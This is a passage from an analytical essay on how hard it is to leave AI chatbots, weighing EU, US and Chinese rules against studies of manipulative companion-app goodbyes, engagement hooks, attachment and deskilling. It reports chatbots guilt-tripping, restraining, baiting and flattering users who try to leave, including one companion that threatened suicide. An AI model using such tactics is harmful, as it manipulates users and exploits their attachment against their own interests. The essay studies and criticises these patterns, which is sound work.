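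### Vague terms, age checks and work left to users

Critics have attacked the wording of the European proposals. ITIF (2026), a science and technology policy think tank, objects that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission has no clinical evidence that the features it targets cause addiction. ITIF also argues that if a feature is addictive whenever it leads to "compulsive" or "excessive" use, books and television might qualify too.

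This is a fair complaint about the word "addictive", but it weakens the case for Article 17 less than it seems to. The article requires a switch, which can be worth having even if nobody is ill. If officials wrongly classify a harmless feature as compulsive, people who like it can leave it on, so the mistake does users little harm. The company has to pay to build the switch, but the cost is usually small.

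Vagueness is a bigger problem in the KIDS Act because a provider would have to remove, or never build, any feature that seemed likely to create emotional dependency. Roeingh points out that consistently warm and agreeable replies can make a chatbot feel like a friend even if it never calls itself one. The same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. A cautious provider might make its chatbot cold to every minor, including a lonely teenager it could have comforted. Guidance and examples could reduce the uncertainty, but no wording can remove it, because the provider has to predict an effect that may take months to appear.

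Rules about obstruction have less of this problem. Lawyers can argue about whether a process is "simple", but they can all look at the same screens. A list of banned designs leaves less to argue about, but only for designs that officials have already thought of. The Digital Fairness Act therefore lets the Commission add to its list without passing a new law. The table of provisions accompanying Sibony and colleagues' commentary also includes a ban on any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital fairness rules. That ban might apply to a company that provided the required button and then surrounded it with distractions.

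A rule that protects only minors works only if the company can tell who is a minor. Washington's duties apply when an operator knows a user's age or directs its chatbot at minors, so the maker of a general-purpose chatbot may have a reason not to find out. Parents are not a reliable substitute for such a rule. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a survey of French families in which 40 per cent of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, while their parents' answers put the figure at 26 per cent. Among the children of that age who used AI, 14 per cent said they confided in it.

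Requiring companies to check users' ages would give them fewer excuses, but then Ruth might have to show her passport to prove her age. In its limits on personalised advertising and pricing, the Digital Fairness Act tries to avoid this by not requiring companies to collect more data to identify minors. The limits can therefore miss children whom companies haven't identified as minors. An age check also makes joining harder, so under a pure symmetry rule, a company that required a passport at sign-up could require one again at cancellation.

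The simpler answer for simulated distress is to protect everyone. A guilt appeal gives adults nothing of value either, and a general ban would not need an age check. Some adults may enjoy a character who sulks when they leave, but they could ask for that explicitly. Rules that take away something useful, such as memory, are better limited to children.

The objection that matters most for the exit test comes from Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights, who argues that the Digital Fairness Act leaves users to protect themselves against features that companies deliberately design and test. The Commission considered requiring attention-maximising features to be off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Among respondents to its consultation who supported EU action on addictive design,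 58 per cent preferred letting people opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies turned a legal protection into a nuisance and critics then blamed the law. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, likewise warns that one of the proposal's rules could become the new cookie banner.

Domínguez de Olazábal says that an off switch should never become a defence for manipulation, and asks the legislators to clarify how Article 17 relates to the proposal's bans on manipulative design and unfair practices. Thaler and Sunstein's evidence about defaults supports her. Many people who would be better off without a streak counter will never open the settings, however easy the switch is to use. A company could then cite the switch as proof that its users chose to keep the feature.

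The Commission's position also has some force. If features were off by default, everyone who likes autoplay would have to turn it on, and companies would probably use pop-ups to ask people to do so. A compromise would be to set the default according to how hard the feature is to resist. People notice autoplay when an unwanted video starts, and can stop it, but they may not notice that a chatbot has learned to end each evening's conversation with a question. A switch to turn that off would help only the few who knew what to look for.

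### Obstruction is wrong whatever the intent

Most of the rules on obstruction don't require a finding about motive. A seller violates ROSCA by failing to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges, whether it hid the existing one on purpose or lost it in a careless redesign. Washington's clause on simulated distress doesn't require that anyone designed the chatbot to act hurt. The UK plans to prohibit contract terms that have the purpose or effect of making it disproportionately difficult to cancel a renewal, so the effect alone would be enough.

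Not requiring proof of intent is easy to justify for obstruction, since users lose nothing when a useless confirmation screen is banned, whatever the company intended. It is also practical, because when software has chosen the layout, there might be no human intent for an investigator to prove. A small business with an old website may feel unfairly treated if it breaks such a rule by accident, but the law can consider that when setting the penalty. In the United States, for example, the FTC can obtain civil penalties for breaches of ROSCA only if the company knew, or should have known, that its conduct was illegal.

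Rules about dependence again consider what a feature was designed to do or what effects were foreseeable. Washington's list covers praise "designed to foster emotional attachment" and statements "designed to discourage taking breaks". According to Stanciuc's summary, the off switch in the Digital Fairness Act would apply to features designed or reasonably foreseen to encourage compulsive use. Lawmakers can't ban everything that makes people attached, because kindness and good advice do that too, so they need another criterion to identify the cases they object to. The KIDS Act uses the likely effect on the child, which means regulators don't have to prove intent but must decide when attachment has become dependency.

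## What companion chatbots do when users say goodbye

Washington's bill assumes that some chatbots act hurt when users try to leave. The best evidence for this is in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp. The paper also contains the most direct measurement so far of obstruction by AI systems, so it bears on premise 3, that observers can measure exit cost. The researchers studied how often people say goodbye to chatbots, audited how six companion apps reply, and ran three experiments on the effects of such replies.

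In data from three apps, nearly a quarter of users announced that they were leaving, and they were more likely to do so after a long conversation. A goodbye is useful to a company that wants to keep people talking because it shows who is about to leave. Companion apps can get this signal more often than Amazon, which could show its cancellation pages only to customers who looked for them. Ruth, for example, says goodnight to her chatbot every night.

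The other three quarters leave without saying goodbye, so an audit of farewells can't show how easily they leave. People who say goodbye may also be politer than average, or fonder of the chatbot, and therefore easier to persuade to stay.

### Six tactics on six apps

For the audit, the researchers simulated users who each exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sent a farewell from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers recorded the reply and started again with a new account or a fresh conversation, until they had 200 replies from each app. Two coders then checked the replies for emotional manipulation and found six tactics. The percentages are shares of the manipulative replies and add up to more than 100 because some replies combined tactics.

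1. Premature exit (34 per cent): the chatbot suggests that the user is leaving too soon.
2. Emotional neglect (21 per cent): it implies that leaving will hurt it.
3. Emotional pressure to respond (20 per cent): it asks questions that push the user to answer.
4. Fear of missing out (16 per cent): it hints at something the user will get by staying.
5. Physical or coercive restraint (13 per cent): it describes holding the user back, or writes as if the user needed its permission to go.
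6. Ignoring the goodbye (3 per cent): it carries on as though the user had not sent one.

The apps differed widely:

| App | Replies with at least one tactic |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps is 37.4 per cent. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas called the figure "much, much larger than any of us had anticipated". The average excludes Flourish, which its makers designed for mental health and wellness. Including it would lower the figure to 31 per cent. A chatbot can evidently provide company without manipulating users who say goodbye, since Flourish gave no manipulative replies in 200. Its true rate under these conditions was very probably below 2 per cent.

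Some of the coding is debatable. The most common tactic was premature exit, which includes replies like "leaving already?" that a human friend might mean kindly. But even without the replies that used it, about a quarter of the replies from the five apps used another tactic. Role play is a bigger complication. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, and a character in a melodrama may grab a visitor's arm because the role calls for it. Some users want that, but the simulated users hadn't asked for it and had exchanged only a few messages before trying to leave.

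Simulated users sent the 1,200 goodbyes to real apps, though the paper's abstract calls them "real farewells". The audit therefore measures how often a new user would have met these tactics in 2025. Someone who had used an app for two years might have met them more or less often.

### How long the replies kept people

In the main experiment, 1,161 participants each talked for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot that the researchers had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. A pop-up then told them that they had finished the required time, and they sent one of three farewells. The chatbot gave a randomly assigned reply, either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. A prominent "End Conversation" button then appeared, and participants could click it and confirm, or keep talking for up to ten minutes.

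| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Messages sent | Words written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye (control) | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 2.5 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 17.4 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 16.1 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 13.8 |
| Premature exit | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 10.5 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 9.9 |

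All five replies delayed users on all three measures. In the most effective reply, which was also the most polite, the chatbot accepted that the user was leaving but said it wanted to tell them one more thing first.

The paper's best-known claim, that manipulative farewells increase engagement "by up to 14x", comes from a single comparison in this experiment. People who got the fear-of-missing-out reply sent 3.60 messages on average, nearly 16 times the control group's 0.23. That is an increase of between 14 and 15 times, which seems to be where the 14 comes from. By the same calculation, they wrote six times more words and stayed five times longer. The multiple for messages is so large mainly because the control group sent almost none. The most effective reply added a little over three messages and 82 seconds to the conversation, and the least effective added 26 seconds.

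People also varied widely around these averages. After the restraint reply, the standard deviation of the time people stayed was about twice the average. Since these times can't be negative, many people must have left quickly while a few stayed for several minutes.

Leaving took the same two clicks in every group. An auditor who counted clicks, as Sheil and colleagues did for news sites, would have scored all six versions the same, even though people took six times as long to leave one as another. The delay came from the conversation, not the interface. Premise 3 holds up fairly well here because the researchers could time the delay, though they needed a neutral goodbye for comparison, just as Sheil and colleagues needed two versions of one newspaper subscription.

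### Curiosity, anger and good manners

The researchers asked participants how much enjoyment, curiosity, guilt and anger they had felt right after the chatbot's reply, because if people had stayed out of enjoyment, the extra minute would have benefited them and it would be odd to call it obstruction. The researchers then ran a mediation analysis to check whether a reply changed a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer or wrote more.

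Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words after all five replies, but not the extra time, which suggests annoyed people typed a quick protest and left. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of these effects.

A follow-up experiment gives more direct evidence that people who stayed longer were not, on average, enjoying themselves more. It compared the manipulative fear-of-missing-out reply with a neutral one among 1,160 people chosen to resemble the American population. Among those who had talked for 15 minutes, the manipulative reply raised curiosity from 52 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but enjoyment was about the same, at 57 compared with 58.

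Curiosity probably explains less of the delay than the paper implies. In the follow-up experiment, it accounted for an estimated six or seven seconds of extra time, while the same reply had kept people for an extra 82 seconds in the main experiment. Participants also rated their feelings only after they had finished talking, so they may have inferred that they were curious from having stayed.

Ordinary manners may explain some of the rest. People learn not to walk away while someone is talking to them, and many apparently apply the rule to chatbots. The researchers read 250 conversations from the main experiment, 50 for each manipulative reply, in which the participant had sent at least one more message. In 43 per cent of them, the participant answered politely. One participant had already made clear that they were leaving, but still reassured the chatbot when it asked whether it mattered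 to them at all. Another treated the restraint reply as a reasonable request and offered to come back after eight that evening.

In about three quarters of the conversations that continued, the participant said again that they wanted to leave. This figure doesn't cover participants who stopped talking after their first goodbye. "Engagement" in this study therefore includes repeated attempts to leave, and a company that looked only at message counts would take a reply like "You can't stop me" as a sign of interest. For the exit test, a second goodbye is a small but clear addition to the effort of leaving, because participants could have pressed the button at any time but evidently felt that they had to answer first.

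### Which tactics customers punish

The last experiment tested whether these replies harm the company that uses them. The researchers showed 1,137 people a short exchange from an imaginary companion app, in which the user said goodbye and the chatbot gave one of the six replies. Participants rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using the app.

The intention to quit, on a 100-point scale, averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after restraint, 70 after emotional neglect and 60 after pressure to respond. The averages after premature exit (48) and fear of missing out (43) were not detectably different from the neutral one. People rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral reply, and the more manipulative they found a reply, the more inclined they were to quit, criticise the app to others or think the company deserved to be sued. However, the averages for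 these three outcomes were not detectably higher after the fear-of-missing-out reply than after the neutral one.

A company that tested all five would therefore find that its most effective tactic was also one of the least likely to drive customers away. Participants were reacting to a few lines from an app they had never used, so real customers may behave differently. Still, the mild dark patterns in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment also worked without making people angry.

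Laws against simulated distress might miss the tactic that worked best, because a chatbot can cheerfully promise one more thing without simulating distress. The laws most obviously cover emotional neglect, which kept people for the shortest time of the five tactics and put many of them off.

Recognising a tactic may weaken it. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), which summarises a talk by De Freitas, people are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity if they perceive manipulative intent. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, was drifting away from character chatbots because they had learned about manipulation in goodbyes. Someone who knows the one-more-thing trick can spot it when it happens, whereas Salvi and colleagues' readers had only a "Sponsored" label to go by.

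### From fifteen minutes to a real relationship

Unlike Ruth, the participants had met the chatbot only 15 minutes earlier, were told by the researchers when to say goodbye, and were paid about $3. The payment could bias the times in either direction. Online workers have reason to finish quickly and start another task, but some may have kept talking because they guessed that the researchers wanted more conversation. Everyone in the main experiment faced the same incentives, though, so the differences between groups are still due to the chatbot's replies.

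The follow-up experiment also tested whether people are easier to keep talking after a longer conversation. Half of the participants talked for 5 minutes before saying goodbye and half for 15, and the fear-of-missing-out reply worked equally well on both groups. De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the tactic works without an existing relationship. That is reasonable when people stay out of curiosity, but ten extra minutes are very little compared with a winter of nightly conversations. As the researchers expected, guilt did not explain why people kept talking to a chatbot they had just met, but it might explain a good deal in Ruth's case.

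Evidence on longer relationships comes from interviews. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat logs. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her. Another woman tried to break up with a Character.ai companion that had become possessive, and it threatened to kill itself if she left. Both relationships ended, but the second woman said the threat had made her afraid to try another.

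An audit of farewells would miss other cases. A man who wanted to give up the app Kindroid went back because his companions seemed alive, waving and moving their mouths when they spoke. A student using ChatGPT as a companion mentioned that he was tired of studying, but did not say goodbye or suggest leaving. Its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began asking what was worrying it.

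Chen and Hiniker recruited people through online forums and by contacting some who had posted about their relationships, so we can't tell from these stories how common such behaviour is. But the stories show that appeals like those in the audit also occur in relationships that last for months, and can involve much bigger decisions than when to go to bed.

None of the experiments measured lasting harm. If each goodnight took Ruth an extra 82 seconds, she would lose about eight hours in a year, which is irritating but not disastrous. She might also learn to ignore the replies after a week. The harm would be much greater if she regularly stayed up until three, or if she gave up trying to leave because leaving had become unpleasant. To measure lasting harm, researchers would have to vary how a companion replies to its existing users' goodbyes and follow those users for months. The companies could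 easily run such an experiment, but almost anyone else would find it difficult.

There is also no comparison with human conversations. Friends on the phone often say "oh, before you go", and a talkative relative can probably extend a call by more than 82 seconds. Unlike a relative, though, a company could easily test several farewells on thousands of users to see which one keeps them talking.

### Clinginess that nobody designed

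A manipulative reply doesn't prove that anyone at the company planned it. Developers may have told the chatbot to discourage people from leaving. They may instead have trained it on signals such as conversation length, which would reward any reply that delayed a goodbye. Or the model may have learned this from its training text, since lovers in fiction often protest when their partner leaves. De Freitas and colleagues leave open how the behaviour arises and whether designers know how common it is.

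Training on engagement could make chatbots clingy even if no one intended it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined chat logs, including those of people who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with chatbots. Conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to continue longer after a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. These are correlations, and people who are enjoying a long conversation may be more likely to flirt. But training that rewarded long conversations would also reward whatever chatbot behavior tends to accompany them, whether or not it made them longer.

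*Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, accepts that such patterns can emerge from a model's behaviour without intent to deceive, and may persist even when a company tries to remove them. It also argues that differences between platforms point to design choices. The audit supports this argument, since PolyBuzz's rate was more than four times Chai's and Flourish's was zero. Flourish's result doesn't show which choice made the difference, because the app may have had a different model, different instructions or users with different expectations.

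An investigator with access to the system could separate these causes by removing the character's instructions and repeating the goodbyes, or by testing the model before and after the company trained it on engagement. Outsiders can't run these tests because they see only the replies. The cause matters less for judging whether the chatbot makes it harder for users to leave than for judging the company. The company was careless if it didn't know its chatbot begged people to stay, but if it had seen the figures and didn't change the chatbot, it chose to let the begging continue.

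### Hooks at the end of every answer

General-purpose assistants, by contrast, often end an answer with a question or an offer, which prolongs the conversation by giving users something to respond to before they think of leaving. *How AI chatbots manipulate you and undermine your privacy* quotes Joshi and colleagues' observation that Claude and ChatGPT frequently do this, and relates it to the infinite scroll and autoplay of social media.

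One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* said that every chat ended with a series of questions, and another recalled thinking, "Stop trying to make me continue talking to you". Newser's *Chatbots Are Trapping Us With Endless Engagement Prompts* describes an experiment by Lila Shroff of The Atlantic in which ChatGPT kept offering techniques for relieving a headache, each supposedly quicker than the last. Gemini and Claude were less insistent and more inclined to give a plain answer. If ChatGPT had a quicker technique, it should have given it in the first answer. Holding it back gives the user a reason to stay, as a companion's promise of one more thing does, except that the user hasn't said goodbye.

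In March 2026 OpenAI changed the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's models. According to the news site Particle.news, OpenAI promised in the release notes to use fewer teaser endings such as "you'll never believe". Users had complained that the teasers were annoying and meant to keep them engaged, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT. This complicates the finding that customers don't punish appeals to curiosity, since people may tolerate a single teaser but resent seeing one at the end of every answer.

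When a chatbot ends a message with a question, the conversation may last longer because the user has become interested in the subject, so not every closing question is a tactic to keep the user from leaving. *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026) compared how users responded to similar chatbot messages with and without curiosity-oriented questions. The questions were associated with both more engagement and more curiosity from users, although the pattern varied between datasets.

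A chatbot can also ask too few questions. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) followed conversations on three platforms for four weeks and found that GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, asked fewer follow-up questions over that time. In exploratory comparisons, the model also probed less with people who reported more depression, anxiety or loneliness. If someone tells a chatbot that they can't see the point of anything any more, a polite goodbye is a much worse reply than a question. An evaluation that gave the highest score to the system that ended conversations soonest would reward the wrong reply in this case.

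*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of social behaviour in chatbots, defines engagement hooks more carefully. It counts something as a hook if it extends the conversation, encourages return visits or fosters emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. A question that the task requires is therefore not a hook. If Ruth asks about a headache, an assistant may ask how long she has had it because her answer could change its advice. Offering her a one-minute trick that "most people don't know" doesn't help the assistant decide what to advise.

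The definition is harder to apply when people don't know what they want. Ruth might ask for a recipe because she is lonely and would welcome a question about her day. When she says goodbye, most of that doubt is gone, because she has said she wants to leave. Unless there is reason to fear for her safety, a chatbot that replies with another question is asking for more of her time than she offered.

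## Dependence that makes leaving hard without any obstruction

People might find it very hard to leave a chatbot, even if it says goodbye politely and lets them cancel in one click, because they have become attached to it, lost skills or lost alternatives. An auditor who opens a new account won't find this dependence, since it develops only in people who have used the product for a while.

### Attachment

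Psychologists recognise attachment by four signs: people stay close to someone, feel distress when separated from them, go to them for comfort, and draw enough security from them to get on with the rest of life. According to Harvard's D3, De Freitas argues that users of AI companions show all four. The last sign describes a bond that makes people more independent, so distress at separation doesn't by itself show that an attachment is bad for someone.

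Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested what makes people attached to AI. They altered the internal workings of Llama 3.1, an openly available model, to produce five versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in the user. About 2,000 British adults each talked with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

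When each week's conversations ended, people who had a warm version were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale than people who had a cold one. They also relied on it slightly more. Moderate warmth produced the most attachment, while the warmest version put some people off. The typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the unaltered Llama to that moderate level.

But the warm versions' lead in enjoyment shrank. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, and only 4 points more by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues found that 23 per cent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they compare to addiction. That figure means little alone, because some people's scores would fit the pattern by chance. The comparison between versions is better evidence. For every 23 people who talked to a warm version instead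 of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. A month with a warm version also had no detectable benefit for people's emotional or social health.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down, and let them either finish immediately or stay to say goodbye. Their pay was fixed, so those who stayed spent extra time for no extra money. Even so, 44 per cent stayed. They had reported much more sadness at the end of the week's conversations than those who left (66 points against 36). The odds of staying were also about twice as high as among people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once. But the warm versions did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones on average, so some of the goodbyes may have been good manners, as in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

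Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes. This slightly weakens the case for the KIDS Act's limit on memory, although the participants were adults and the model had only a month of short conversations to remember.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type or speak, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start.

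Participants chose how long to talk, though, so loneliness may have caused the long conversations. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Average use was just over five minutes a day, and most people showed little dependence, so the trial provides little evidence about someone who talks to a companion chatbot all evening.

The two trials also had conflicting results on intimate conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that people who discussed their feelings relied on the AI more than people who discussed politics. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, people given personal topics became slightly less dependent than people who could talk about anything. Stopping a chatbot from discussing personal matters might therefore not reduce dependence.

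### When companies take a companion away

Companies have sometimes removed or changed a companion while people were still attached to it. In February 2023 the maker of Replika blocked erotic role play with its companions, and Vice reported that users were in crisis over the sudden rejection. The company restored the feature the next month for people who had joined before the change. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a companion before an update made it colder. The user knew it wasn't human but still grieved, and then gave up the companion completely.

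OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 and restored it for paying subscribers after users protested. OpenAI (2026) explained that some of them had wanted more time to move their work to another model. Those users mainly faced the work of switching, but The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that others had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing responses. OpenAI announced its final retirement from ChatGPT about two weeks in advance, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That share is a poor measure of attachment because only subscribers could choose the model. It still amounts to a great many people, given how many use ChatGPT.

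The largest closures followed China's 2026 measures on human-like AI, which also require a convenient way to end a conversation. *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (Sixth Tone, 2026) reports that the policy banned AI services "that lead to emotional dependence". In response, several big companies withdrew the features that let users create their own characters. *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (Fu, 2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days and never got to say goodbye.

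A rule meant to prevent dependence therefore caused the most pain to people who were already dependent. The companies could have reduced that pain at little cost by giving users longer notice, a copy of their conversations and a chance to say goodbye. According to *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026), ByteDance's Doubao gave users 12 days' notice and a further three months to look at their data, while Alibaba's Qwen gave six days' notice before it disabled characters users had made.

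### Loss and freedom

These closures show how much people lost, but not whether they had been free to leave. Li apparently had not wanted to leave. Someone can grieve for a companion they could have given up at any time, much as a regular might be miserable when a favourite café closes.

*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) paraphrases a post by a user who had long wanted to quit chatbots but kept putting it off. The user sometimes stayed up talking to them until early morning before work, and had stopped writing fan fiction. Eventually they removed everything related to chatbots from their devices, left the online forums and cancelled their subscription. They mentioned no obstacle to any of these steps. This user might have been relieved if the company had closed the service a year earlier.

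Forcing users to stop using an AI system shows how much they lose without it. To measure how free they are to leave, researchers have to follow people who have decided to quit and count how many succeed. Experiments that pay people to quit fall between these two methods, because participants agree to leave but the money gives them a reason that ordinary users don't have.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to observing voluntary departures. The researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. Of those 439, 108 (a quarter) had stopped using it. The most intensive users were the most likely to have continued, but using it for companionship or confiding in it made no clear difference. Heavy users may have stayed because they were dependent or because they liked it more. To tell which, we would need to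 know how many of the 331 who stayed had tried to stop.

### Loss of skill

Ruth would know at once if she missed her chatbot, but she might not notice that she had become worse at making decisions until she had to make one alone. Researchers can detect this kind of loss by testing people after taking the AI away.

The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths that could become cancerous, and AI can point out suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced Polish doctors performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their clinics introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a common precancerous growth, fell by 6 percentage points.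 The doctors weren't randomly assigned to use AI, so a change in their patients could explain some of the fall.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The researchers counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian and Polish percentages below measure slightly different things.

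| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Later, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | not studied | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group was detectably worse after using AI than before. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each colonoscopy. This is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish study. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Their rate could also have fallen to roughly 23 per cent within the margin of error, a drop nearly as large as the Polish one. And the Norwegians had stopped using AI, whereas the Polish doctors' clinics were still using it. A doctor who has AI for some patients may search less carefully without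 it.

Learning experiments have produced clearer losses. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), people solved fraction problems either alone or with GPT-5, which already had the answers. After 12 problems, the researchers removed the AI without warning and set three more. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these and skipped nearly twice as many as people who had worked alone, who solved 74 per cent.

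That gap was probably an overestimate. The researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but the AI could have helped weak participants solve enough to stay in. In a second experiment they tested everyone beforehand, and the gap among 585 people shrank to 71 per cent against 77.

The AI group may have lost willingness more than ability, since people don't forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. They had missed some practice, and some may have seen little point in doing by hand what a machine had just done for them, especially as there was no penalty for wrong answers. A loss of willingness would still make leaving harder, because someone who gives up quickly without AI will soon want it back.

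How people used the AI seems to matter a great deal. In the second experiment, participants who mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people who never had the AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar among programmers learning an unfamiliar software library. On average, those with AI scored 17 per cent lower on a quiz and saved no significant time. InfoQ (2026) reports that 52 engineers took part, and that those who asked the AI about concepts scored at least 65 per cent, while those who had it write the code scored below 40 per cent.

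AI can also leave people more capable. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes in which 211 people took a supervised test without AI. Those who had earlier access to an assistant scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain came mainly from people who had asked the assistant to explain things. In all three studies people chose how to use the AI, so keener learners may have asked for explanations more often. But the pattern suggests that designers could avoid some loss of skill by making explanations as easy to get as answers.

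People may also misjudge how much they can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. Those who asked for help did worse in the last stage than their assisted scores suggested, while those who didn't ask did better than their earlier scores. If Ruth judged her abilities by the work she did with her chatbot, she would probably expect leaving to be easier than it is.

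### Loss of alternatives

Ruth's alternatives to the chatbot are mainly people. If she stops asking her sister for advice, her sister may stop offering it. This can happen even if Ruth doesn't treat the chatbot as a friend, because asking for a recipe can also be a reason to phone someone.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 625 ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity. The researchers randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and blocked the main services in their browsers. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The two groups didn't differ detectably in how much time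 they spent working.

The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after participants could use AI again. It had been larger among people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not among those who spent more time on it each day. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines. An evaluator who looked only at daily screen time would miss this.

These results are fairly reassuring for the exit test. The participants' friends and colleagues were still available, and two weeks was long enough to start turning to them again. But the study included only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably excluded many of the most dependent, as the Facebook experiments did. Someone who has let every friendship lapse could find two weeks without AI much lonelier.

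Alternatives can also become less appealing to a user while remaining available. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed personal problems with different chatbots over three weeks. Those whose chatbot consistently agreed with them spent as much time with other people as those with a neutral chatbot, but enjoyed that time slightly less (5.5 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.7). The flattering chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as the people in their lives did. The effect is small, but Ruth's sister might seem like harder work to someone who talks every night to a companion that always agrees.

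In Zhang and colleagues' survey, people who were more engaged with Character.AI also spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing. Those measurements came from the same follow-up survey, so people may have turned to chatbots because they already had fewer people to see.

Data can make a product hard to leave in the same way. Qwen's users lost access to both their past conversations and the settings that gave their characters a personality, so they would have had to recreate a companion from memory. Letting users export this data would help only partly. Li could load all 700,000 words into another chatbot and still feel that it wasn't the same boyfriend.

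### Glasses, therapists and tutors

Three familiar kinds of help show how to apply the rule that only avoidable dependence counts against an influencer.

A short-sighted woman may be unable to drive, read a street sign or recognise a friend across the road without her glasses. She depends on them almost completely, but her optician has done nothing wrong. Weaker lenses would make her less dependent only by helping her less. She does not depend on the optician, because she can buy her next pair somewhere else.

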